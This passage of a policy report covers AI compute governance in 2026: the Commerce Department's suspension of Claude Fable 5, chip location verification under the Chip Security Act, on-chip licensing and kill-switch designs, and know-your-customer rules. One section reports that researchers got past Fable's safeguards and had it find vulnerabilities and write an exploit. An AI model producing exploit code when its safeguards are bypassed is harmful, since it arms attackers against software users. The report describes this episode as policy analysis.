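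If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details, log the internet address and time of each access, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to keep records for seven years of how it carried out these duties, and the attorney general could have requested them. It would also have needed the ability to shut down everything the customer was running.

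The clause would have covered a few very rich customers, most of them companies, rather than everyone who rents a computer. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million hours on an H100 at full speed, and a customer who rented one chip for a year would use fewer than 9,000. The clause also would not have required operators to inspect prompts or the contents of training data. It still went further than SB 53 does, because it would have required one private business to investigate another and keep the results for the state.

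Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which left out SB 1047's customer clause.

### How the government suspended Claude Fable 5

The strictest control the US government has placed on an AI model came from outside these laws. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI," according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

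Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small number of partners working on cyber defense. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

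The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had gotten around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted only when the company refused. Anthropic called the method narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported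 that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. The company ran these tests itself, but the results make it harder to explain why Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models.

Commerce used an export-law tool called an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. The government had often sent such letters to chip companies to stop sales to China, according to Just Security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees these controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

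The law probably does not reach this far. Lutnick's letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export only if someone "releases" the technology. A Fable user receives answers from the model but never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. The essay replies that the rules don't treat sharing a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

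Rozenshtein thought the authority was at least plausible, because a model's weights are technology in the ordinary sense and some of its answers might contain information that export law controls. But he was unsure whether remote use counted as an export, and noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access to controlled technology. A legal technology company challenged the letter in court on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

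### What was voluntary afterwards

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models and said it would notify officials of significant misuse patterns. Anthropic had already begun requiring customer data to be kept for 30 days when it launched Fable, before the letter, so it could investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

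No published order required any of these measures, but Anthropic announced the promises about access and misuse on the day the government lifted its controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." Because Kessler can block a company's product, companies that hear this will not regard the June framework as entirely optional.

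This is better evidence for Chau's argument than anything in the licensing proposals. The government did not order Anthropic to read users' conversations, and a promise to report misuse patterns need not involve names. But Anthropic had to shut down Fable for everyone because it didn't know who its users were, so any company that wants to avoid a similar shutdown has a reason to identify its users. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a business customer might also have to keep its own foreign employees away from any internal tool that sends requests to a controlled model. Officials can track physical stocks of chips by serial number, as R Street Institute observes, but they can track access to software only by tracking the people who use it.

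Commerce relied on export law and the executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, so the episode doesn't show that safety statutes lead to identity checks. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both concluded that Congress should write a proper process for blocking dangerous models. A statute could require public reasons, a standard of evidence and a right of appeal, all of which the June letter lacked. It could also bar officials from making a model's release depend on tracking its users. But it would give the government a permanent power to block models, and officials could still press companies in private if Congress left the export powers unchanged.

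The closest federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. The original bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but in November Trahan released an outline that would allow stronger state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. At the start of December, she was still rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

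## What does checking an AI chip's location reveal?

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have brought many of them in through other countries. Congress is now close to requiring location verification, which means checking where exported chips are. The best-known method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message. That time indicates roughly where the chip is but not what it is computing, though the government records that would accompany these checks contain more information.

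### How a chip's reply limits its distance

A company or agency sets up a server at a known place, such as a building in Singapore. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the chip must have signed it after receiving it. The server also times the exchange.

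Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. The maximum distance is therefore:

distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of the server, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in optical fiber. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. A verifier who wanted to be certain would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives 600 km. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that the chip is far away.

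A circle with a radius of 400 km covers about as much land as Spain. Using several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be where their circles overlap. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill now before Congress, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, or 80 km. A single server could achieve that only if the chip's reply arrived within 0.8 milliseconds. The fund says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips but doesn't report their accuracy, so the 50-mile figure is only a supporter's claim.

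Export enforcement can often work with much less precision. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds isn't in mainland China. The check is harder in Hanoi, which is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a reply would have to reach a server there within about 1.5 milliseconds.

GPS is far more precise than the delay method. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from the timing of satellite signals, usually to within a few meters, which is enough to identify a house. But it needs an antenna that can pick up weak signals, which is difficult inside a data center. The verifier also has to trust the position the device reports, whereas with the delay method the server does the timing itself.

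False reports are a known limit of all these methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a nonprofit that runs coalitions of technology companies, warns that locations reported by the device itself are easy to fake. It calls delay-based methods complex and often unreliable for finding a precise location. Delay-based methods have some protection against faking because added delay can only make a chip look farther away. But they also depend on the chip's key staying secret, and smugglers have a strong financial incentive to extract it.

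### What the company and the government learn

The exchange shows the server which chip answered, when, from what network address, and how far away it could be. It contains no prompts, training data or model weights. If the chip doesn't answer, it may be in China, or it may be broken or switched off.

Chip operators already collect more revealing information than a chip's location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that they track each chip's temperature and power use, and that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. Nvidia sells tools for this monitoring. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which can also verify a chip's identity and location, covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

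The fund is right that a location check doesn't need access to any of this. Outsiders could inspect the code to settle the separate question of whether the software does only what it is supposed to do. The fund says the software would be transparent and the chip's owner would control it.

The reply doesn't include the owner's name either. The name comes from sales and shipping records, and anyone who matches those records to the replies has a list of who holds which chips and where. The main privacy question is therefore who keeps that list.

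### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 in the House and S. 1705 in the Senate) would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export or resell within a foreign country. The bill has changed a good deal since its sponsors introduced it. Its lead sponsor, Republican Representative Bill Huizenga, offered the June 2026 version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticized the original version. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) compares the original version's deadlines with later ones. Rehman is a blogger who supports the bill and says she has no legal experience.

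| | As introduced, May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export categories | 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090, 4A003.z | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related or equivalent items, if designed or marketed for data centers |
| Deadline for requiring the checks | 180 days | One year |
| Reports to Commerce | When a company has "credible information" of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require them when a check can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted |

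Category 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Category 5A002.z covers products that have encryption functions and reach the same performance levels.

Timing a chip's replies is only one of the permitted mechanisms. A data center with no outside network connection could instead have periodic on-site audits or inventories. An American company that keeps continuous control of its chips abroad could certify that they are all accounted for. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. An auditor who walks through a data center may well see more than signal timing would reveal, so the offline route isn't necessarily more private. Rehman objects that audits described only as "periodic" would give smugglers time to prepare.

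The original bill would have required companies to report evidence of a problem. The June version would let Commerce demand a report whenever a company lacked evidence that all was well, after giving it reasonable time to repair the mechanism. The government would therefore receive reports about a larger number of honest owners. The version that a House committee passed in March made these reports mandatory, while the June amendment leaves the decision to Commerce.

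The June amendment to the Act would let Commerce keep its own record of every exported chip's location and current end user, and compel anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or guarding the chips to supply the information. It wouldn't require or rule out a live feed to the government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that the Act "does not permit government surveillance" is therefore too strong. The Fund reasons that companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only when they had credible evidence of a problem.

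The amendment also sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep this record or what else officials may use it for. It carries over a provision of existing export law that generally keeps companies' information from the public. It also carries over one that exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company that thought officials were misusing the record would have trouble challenging them.

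Rehman wants Congress to make the record mandatory, partly because it could later help verify an international treaty on AI. She has no part in writing the law, but her suggestion illustrates the critics' worry that a record created to catch smugglers could be used for other purposes.

### Could the rules reach gaming cards or home computers?

The June amendment excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center" and the CPUs in ordinary computers, so it does not cover gaming cards, laptops or phones. Commerce would have to keep revising the definition so that it covered only data-center products.

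This exclusion matters because the export categories alone can cover gaming cards. In 2023, the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card to China because its performance was high enough to fall under category 3A090. The original bill relied on these categories, so it could have required location checks on some gaming cards sold abroad. People reasonably worried about that in 2025, and the June wording addresses the problem. A workstation card that its maker also markets for servers would still be a difficult case.

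The Act also applies only to exports and transfers abroad. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States, so someone who bought an H100 and kept it in Ohio would have no new duty. Commerce could record someone in Germany who bought a used H100 as its end user, but very few private individuals buy H100s, which cost $40,000 each.

Americans could still be affected indirectly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn the locations of chips in American government or military systems. That risk is smaller if the mechanism is software that only foreign operators install than if it is part of every chip. The June amendment favors the software approach, since it doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location verification that needs physical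 changes to hardware. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, which Nvidia has publicly opposed.

### How close the Act is to becoming law

According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the Chip Security Act, Huizenga introduced the House bill on May 15, 2025, with Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead, and Republican Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. That August, Huizenga drafted a version as an amendment that would have required location verification before export, according to the House Rules Committee (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

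Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Huizenga's June amendment was for the House version, which passed 216–212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate's version stalled on July 14, when a motion to begin debate failed. But Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act to it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks, who backs the chip bills. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act was in the Senate text by November.

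Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final defense bill.

On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the measure needed to go into the final package. Citing anonymous sources, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chip bills had changed very little in the negotiations. The Act was likely to become law, but Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it. Under the June version, Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to write the rules.

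### Would tracking stop smuggling?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an introduction to research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 together. She equates that to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Smuggling is secret, so these estimates are uncertain, but prosecutors have brought enough cases to show that it happens.

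The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. This is good evidence for electronic checks, because a dummy server may fool an inspector who counts boxes, but it can't sign a challenge with the missing chip's key. The same editorial mentions a plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That would be about $280,000 per chip, close to the price of an eight-chip server, so the 600 probably refers to servers.

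Location checks can enforce only the limits that a government chooses to set, and smuggling was not China's only way to get American chips. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, almost twice Tavenner's figure for smuggling. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200, the best chip it was allowed to sell there.

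The fund, the advocacy arm of an AI safety organization, has a political interest in the bill because it wants stronger controls on advanced AI. Chip makers have a financial interest in opposing the bill. The fund argues that they profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

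Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said Nvidia put nothing in writing. But on November 30, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require many overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. The software will verify the location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. This makes it hard to keep calling chip tracking infeasible, but Nvidia hasn't shown that the software works against owners who are determined to deceive it.

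The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected that tracking would need extra components and more power, which is much less likely if a software update is enough. Its broader worry, that any compulsory function gives attackers something new to exploit, still applies. The center also compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read users' communications. The fund replies that location software couldn't read anything, which is a large difference. The flaw that the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found in Clipper in 1994 is a better warning about evasion than about spying, because it let users avoid the government's access while appearing to comply.

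The center's best argument is that a chip's location reveals little unless you also know who controls the chip. A chip in Singapore might belong to Google or Microsoft, or to a Chinese shell company training a model there. Even a perfect location check would give the same result in each case. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. Enforcing a rule like that requires information about customers, which a location check can't provide.

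## Could governments switch off or restrict chips remotely?

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but it can't stop the chip from working. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act would help officials find diverted chips but not disable them. Some researchers want chips that an outsider could also limit or stop. They call this on-chip governance, which means building functions into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) to report on, limit or halt its use. Most of these functions wouldn't read anyone's data, so the main objection to them is about control.

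Two reports from January 2024 set out the basic ideas. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS proposed a secure module on each AI chip that would check for approved firmware and a valid license. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described two designs, offline licensing and fixed sets, that might let the United States export chips it would otherwise restrict.

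### How the designs would work

With offline licensing, a regulator or manufacturer issues a digitally signed license that allows one specific chip to perform a set number of operations. The chip checks the signature and counts its own operations. When it reaches the limit, it slows down or stops until the owner installs a new license. A license for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations would last 30 days on an H100 running at full speed.

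The issuer can stop the chip by withholding the next license. This requires no signal to the chip, so the owner can't prevent it by disconnecting the chip from the network. The issuer learns roughly how much the owner uses the chip, but not what for.

A remote halt is a signed command to stop a chip. It could work within seconds, but only if the chip receives it, and a smuggler would keep the chip offline. A designer could prevent this by making the chip shut down whenever it lost contact, which would amount to a license lasting a few minutes. A network failure would then stop honest owners' chips too.

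Under a "fixed set" design, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. Owners could run finished models on a small group but couldn't join many groups into a supercomputer. A set of 256 H100s running at full speed would need more than 12 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody would have to monitor the owner after the sale. But the limit wouldn't prevent misuse of a model that fits on one set, and developers might learn to train across slower connections.

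Chips can also sign records of what they have done. Nvidia's data-center chips can already sign a statement of their configuration, which cloud customers use to check that nobody has tampered with the system. A workload record would go further, perhaps by counting the operations in a training run or storing a digital fingerprint of the model at intervals. An inspector could use the record to check a company's claims, but not to stop the chip. The effect on privacy depends on what the record contains and who receives it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the CNAS design would require users to report processing data to manufacturers.

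| Design | What an outsider could do | What an outsider would learn | How far it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring license | Stop or slow the chip by not renewing | Roughly how much the owner uses it | Published designs for AI chips; Intel has sold server processors with features that a license unlocks |
| Fixed set | Nothing after the sale | Nothing | A design; Nvidia has sold export chips with slower connections |
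| Signed workload record | Check the owner's claims | Whatever the record includes | Chips sign their configuration; workload records are still research |
| Remote halt | Stop any chip that receives the command | Little or nothing | Nvidia says its chips have no such function |

James Petrie argued in a 2024 paper that manufacturers could add a basic form of firmware-based offline licensing to some existing chips within about a year. Based on Nvidia's public documents, the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features already. But Petrie conceded that someone with the right equipment could defeat this basic version by attacking the hardware, though doing so on thousands of chips might be expensive.

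A more ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would put a second processor beside the AI chip to monitor its use and enforce rules, with both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Governments could agree on new rules and update the processor, so the same hardware could enforce a narrow rule now and a much broader one later. This flexibility would be useful for a treaty, but buyers couldn't know what restrictions their chips would eventually enforce.

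### Does the Chip Security Act require a kill switch?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it forbids kill switches, while critics say it could lead to them. The two sides are mostly describing different versions of the bill. The critics' version is the original from May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). It gave the Commerce Department a year to study further mechanisms for exported chips, including "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. It then gave Commerce two years to require any mechanism it had found appropriate.

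The Center for Cybersecurity Policy overstated even the original bill when it wrote that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch, because Commerce could have concluded that no such mechanism was appropriate. But the critics had good reason to worry, because the study could serve any national security or foreign policy objective that Commerce chose, and the bill did not rule out remote disablement.

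A later draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, 2025, marked both study topics for removal. It also added the clause that supporters quote, about mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in approved places. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), drafted that August, kept both changes.

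| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of workload checks and of altering smuggled chips | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Clause on kill switches and geofencing | None | Included | Included |
| Further mechanisms that Commerce identifies as appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

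The later versions are much milder, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is wrong that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. In Huizenga's June amendment, the clause only prevents anyone from reading the Act as directing Commerce to require one, and another clause preserves Commerce's other powers under export law. Commerce would also have to keep reviewing possible improvements, including any method it considered appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use". An official could argue that this covers disabling a stolen chip. A chip maker could reply that the Act is about detecting diversion, which switching off a chip doesn't do. Congress could settle the matter by changing the clause into a prohibition.

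Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, has wanted remote control of chips from the beginning. Reuters reported before the bill's introduction that he planned to have regulators prevent unlicensed chips from booting up. In November 2026, Infobae reported that he would propose a bill the following year to require licenses for operating advanced processors, and that each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. His plans are strong evidence for critics' view that chip tracking is a first step. The separate bill also suggests that he doesn't expect the Act to establish licensing.

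### Nvidia, China and the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had one.

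Five days later, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He wrote that Nvidia's chips did not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a permanent kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments something to attack, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He accepted that phone owners can find or erase their phones remotely, but said that they choose to use those features.

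Both sides had commercial reasons for what they said. China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and Nvidia wanted to keep selling there. The dispute shows that a proposal in Congress can make foreign buyers suspicious of American chips before it becomes law, but it is not evidence that the H20 contained a kill switch.

Nvidia has since announced that some overseas cloud companies must use Fleet Intelligence, which reports their chips' locations. This weakens Reber's distinction between mandatory and optional functions. But Nvidia can require these reports without being able to disable the chips, so the requirement doesn't break its promise about kill switches.

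### How close is the comparison with the Clipper chip?

Reber and other opponents of on-chip controls often cite the Clipper chip of 1993, a telephone encryption device that the National Security Agency designed with built-in access for the police. Each chip had a unique secret key. The government split a copy of each key between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department, and investigators would need both parts.

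At the start of a call, the sending chip transmitted a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key, along with the chip's identity number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number used to detect errors). The receiving chip decrypted the call only if the checksum was valid. Investigators could use the field to identify the chip, request the two parts of its key and recover the key for the call.

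The flaw that Matt Blaze found in 1994 was in the 16-bit checksum, which had only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random fields until the receiving chip accepted one, which took about 40 minutes on average on the hardware he tested. The call would then have strong encryption, but the field would be useless to the police. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy incorrectly describes the flaw as allowing "unauthorized access" through the backdoor, when it let users block police access.

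The flaw embarrassed the government, and Clipper had other problems. The encryption method was classified, so independent experts couldn't examine it fully. People could get free encryption software that had no government key, and foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones that American agencies could tap. According to the center, only one commercial telephone ever used the chip.

Like the Clipper chip, on-chip licensing would require buyers to trust whoever held a secret key to the hardware, which would give foreign buyers the same reason to look elsewhere. But a licensing key would let its holder decide whether a chip could run, whereas Clipper's key exposed private conversations. A workload record would be closer to Clipper if it revealed what customers were computing.

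The comparison also fails because AI chips are harder to replace. Clipper found so few buyers because people could easily use something else, whereas few companies make competitive AI chips, and an AI developer can't download a substitute. If a government required licenses on AI chips, they would therefore probably be harder to avoid than Clipper was. That would help the government stop smugglers, but it would also leave legitimate owners with fewer ways to escape a government that abused the system.

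### Abuse, theft and the owner's control

A government that can refuse licenses could use that power against a company that criticized it, or against an ally during a trade dispute. When Commerce restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had to send Anthropic a letter, and Anthropic made the dispute public. With expiring licenses, officials could stop a company's computers just by not approving a renewal, and courts often find it harder to correct a delay than to strike down an order. A licensing law could reduce this danger by requiring automatic renewal unless a judge approved a refusal.

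Another safeguard is to split the signing power among several organizations, such as governments, courts and manufacturers. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to stop chips with a halt command but easier to stop them by withholding a license. If four of five key holders must sign, a halt command needs the agreement of four holders, but any two can stop the chips by refusing to sign a license. In general, when *k* of *n* holders must sign a license, *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it. The choice between halt commands and licenses would matter a great deal for the mutual US-Chinese halt in Plan A.

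Splitting keys also protects little if all the holders answer to the same person. Clipper's keys were split between two agencies, but both belonged to the executive branch, so a president who wanted to misuse the keys would have needed two subordinates to cooperate instead of one.

Legal limits wouldn't stop someone who stole the keys. A thief with a licensing key could issue licenses to smugglers but couldn't use it to shut down chips that already had valid licenses. A stolen halt key would be much more dangerous, because its holder could stop a hospital's or power company's AI systems along with everyone else's. Manufacturers already have to guard the keys that approve new firmware. In 2022, hackers stole certificates that Nvidia used to sign Windows drivers, and criminals used them to make malicious software look legitimate. Requiring signatures from four of the five keyholders instead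 of two would make forgery harder, but it would also let an attacker block license renewals by disabling only two keyholders.

Even with an honest government and secure keys, owners would have less control over hardware they had paid for. A company could spend billions on chips that would stop working if the licensing office closed or made a mistake. Long licenses and grace periods would protect owners from brief licensing failures, but would also give smugglers more time to use smuggled chips. Owners would still need permission to keep using their chips, which is what open-source developers dislike most about these plans.

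Open designs would help with some of these problems. If a manufacturer published its firmware and security design, outsiders could look for hidden functions and for flaws like the one Blaze found, though they would still need a way to check that the chips leaving the factory matched the published design. Publication would also show buyers exactly who had the power to stop their chips, but it would not prevent those people from doing so.

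## Must buyers and renters of computing power identify themselves?

Governments learn who is using a chip through know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require sellers to establish and record who their customers are. Location checks and remote switches don't provide this information. A full KYC rule for computing power would require the seller to verify the customer's identity, find out who ultimately owns the customer (the "beneficial owner"), ask what the computing power is for, keep the answers on file, and report some customers or transactions to the government. Ownership matters because American chip restrictions apply to Chinese companies even when they operate abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) therefore advises exporters to trace a buyer's ultimate owners.

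### Buyers and renters

A rule on buyers of AI chips affects few private individuals, but cloud providers rent the same chips by the hour to anyone who can pay, including students and hobbyists.

Suppose an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour (prices vary widely between providers). For $1,000, a student gets 400 hours, or 1.44 million seconds. At the chip's full speed of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, that comes to 1.44 × 10²¹ FLOP. The California and New York laws apply at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 70,000 times as much, which would cost about $70 million. Even at $1 an hour, the student would get only about one part in 28,000 of that threshold.

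A know-your-customer (KYC) rule could leave students out and still cover everyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model, as long as its threshold counted each customer's total operations. California's vetoed SB 1047 took roughly this approach, but the federal measures since 2024 have not.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). Providers would also have had to report transactions in which a foreign person might train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*Commerce Department proposes KYC AI rules for IaaS*, 2024). Another law firm, Mayer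 Brown (2024), compared the identity checks to those banks have long carried out.

The reporting duty applied only to large models, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Secretary of Commerce would have set the technical threshold. The identity checks had no such threshold and covered storage, ordinary servers and free trials as well as AI chips. A student in Nairobi who rented a small server for a website would therefore have had to prove her identity.

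Americans were exempt, but a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. Anthropic had the same problem in 2026, when it shut down Claude Fable 5 for everyone. A provider could accept an American billing address as proof, but then a foreign hacker would only need to supply one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said it had drafted the proposal in light of comments on an earlier notice, and invited more comments by April 29, 2024. It had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that called for the AI reports. Trump left in place the order that called for the identity checks, which he had signed at the end of his first term.

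### What the January 2026 chip rule requires

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander lists five controls on chip makers and then says the Trump administration enacted all of them in January 2026, six months before Plan A appeared. He is referring to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which contains most of what he describes, with some differences.

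| Alexander's description | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Chip makers must get bank-style KYC from their customers | The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or other barred users, and gives Commerce a description of the buyer's KYC procedures |
| Chip makers must prove that their customers do KYC on their own customers | Essentially this: the buyer's procedures must keep barred users from reaching the chips remotely |
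| Customers must promise not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the government | If the buyer rents out the chips, nobody may transfer those weights to users missing from the license without Commerce's authorization |
| Chip makers must certify the physical security of their customers' customers | The exporter describes physical security at the chips' final recipient |
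| Chip makers must submit all chips to an outside lab | An American lab reviews every shipment, but may test only a sample |

Alexander's list leaves out how narrow the rule is. It applies only to companies seeking a license to export Nvidia's H200, or chips of similar or lower performance, to buyers in China or Macau. Commerce used to presume it would refuse such licenses, but it now reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets the conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more applications a year. A buyer in Ohio or Germany faces none of these checks, so the rule is weak evidence that the controls in Plan A already exist.

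One provision could apply to individuals, though not to Americans at home. The exporter must give the Commerce Department a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other places, and the rule sets no minimum amount of use. Read literally, the rule would require the exporter to list a student in Shanghai who planned to rent one H200 for an hour. But exporters can list only the customers their buyers already expect, so most entries will probably be companies.

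### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

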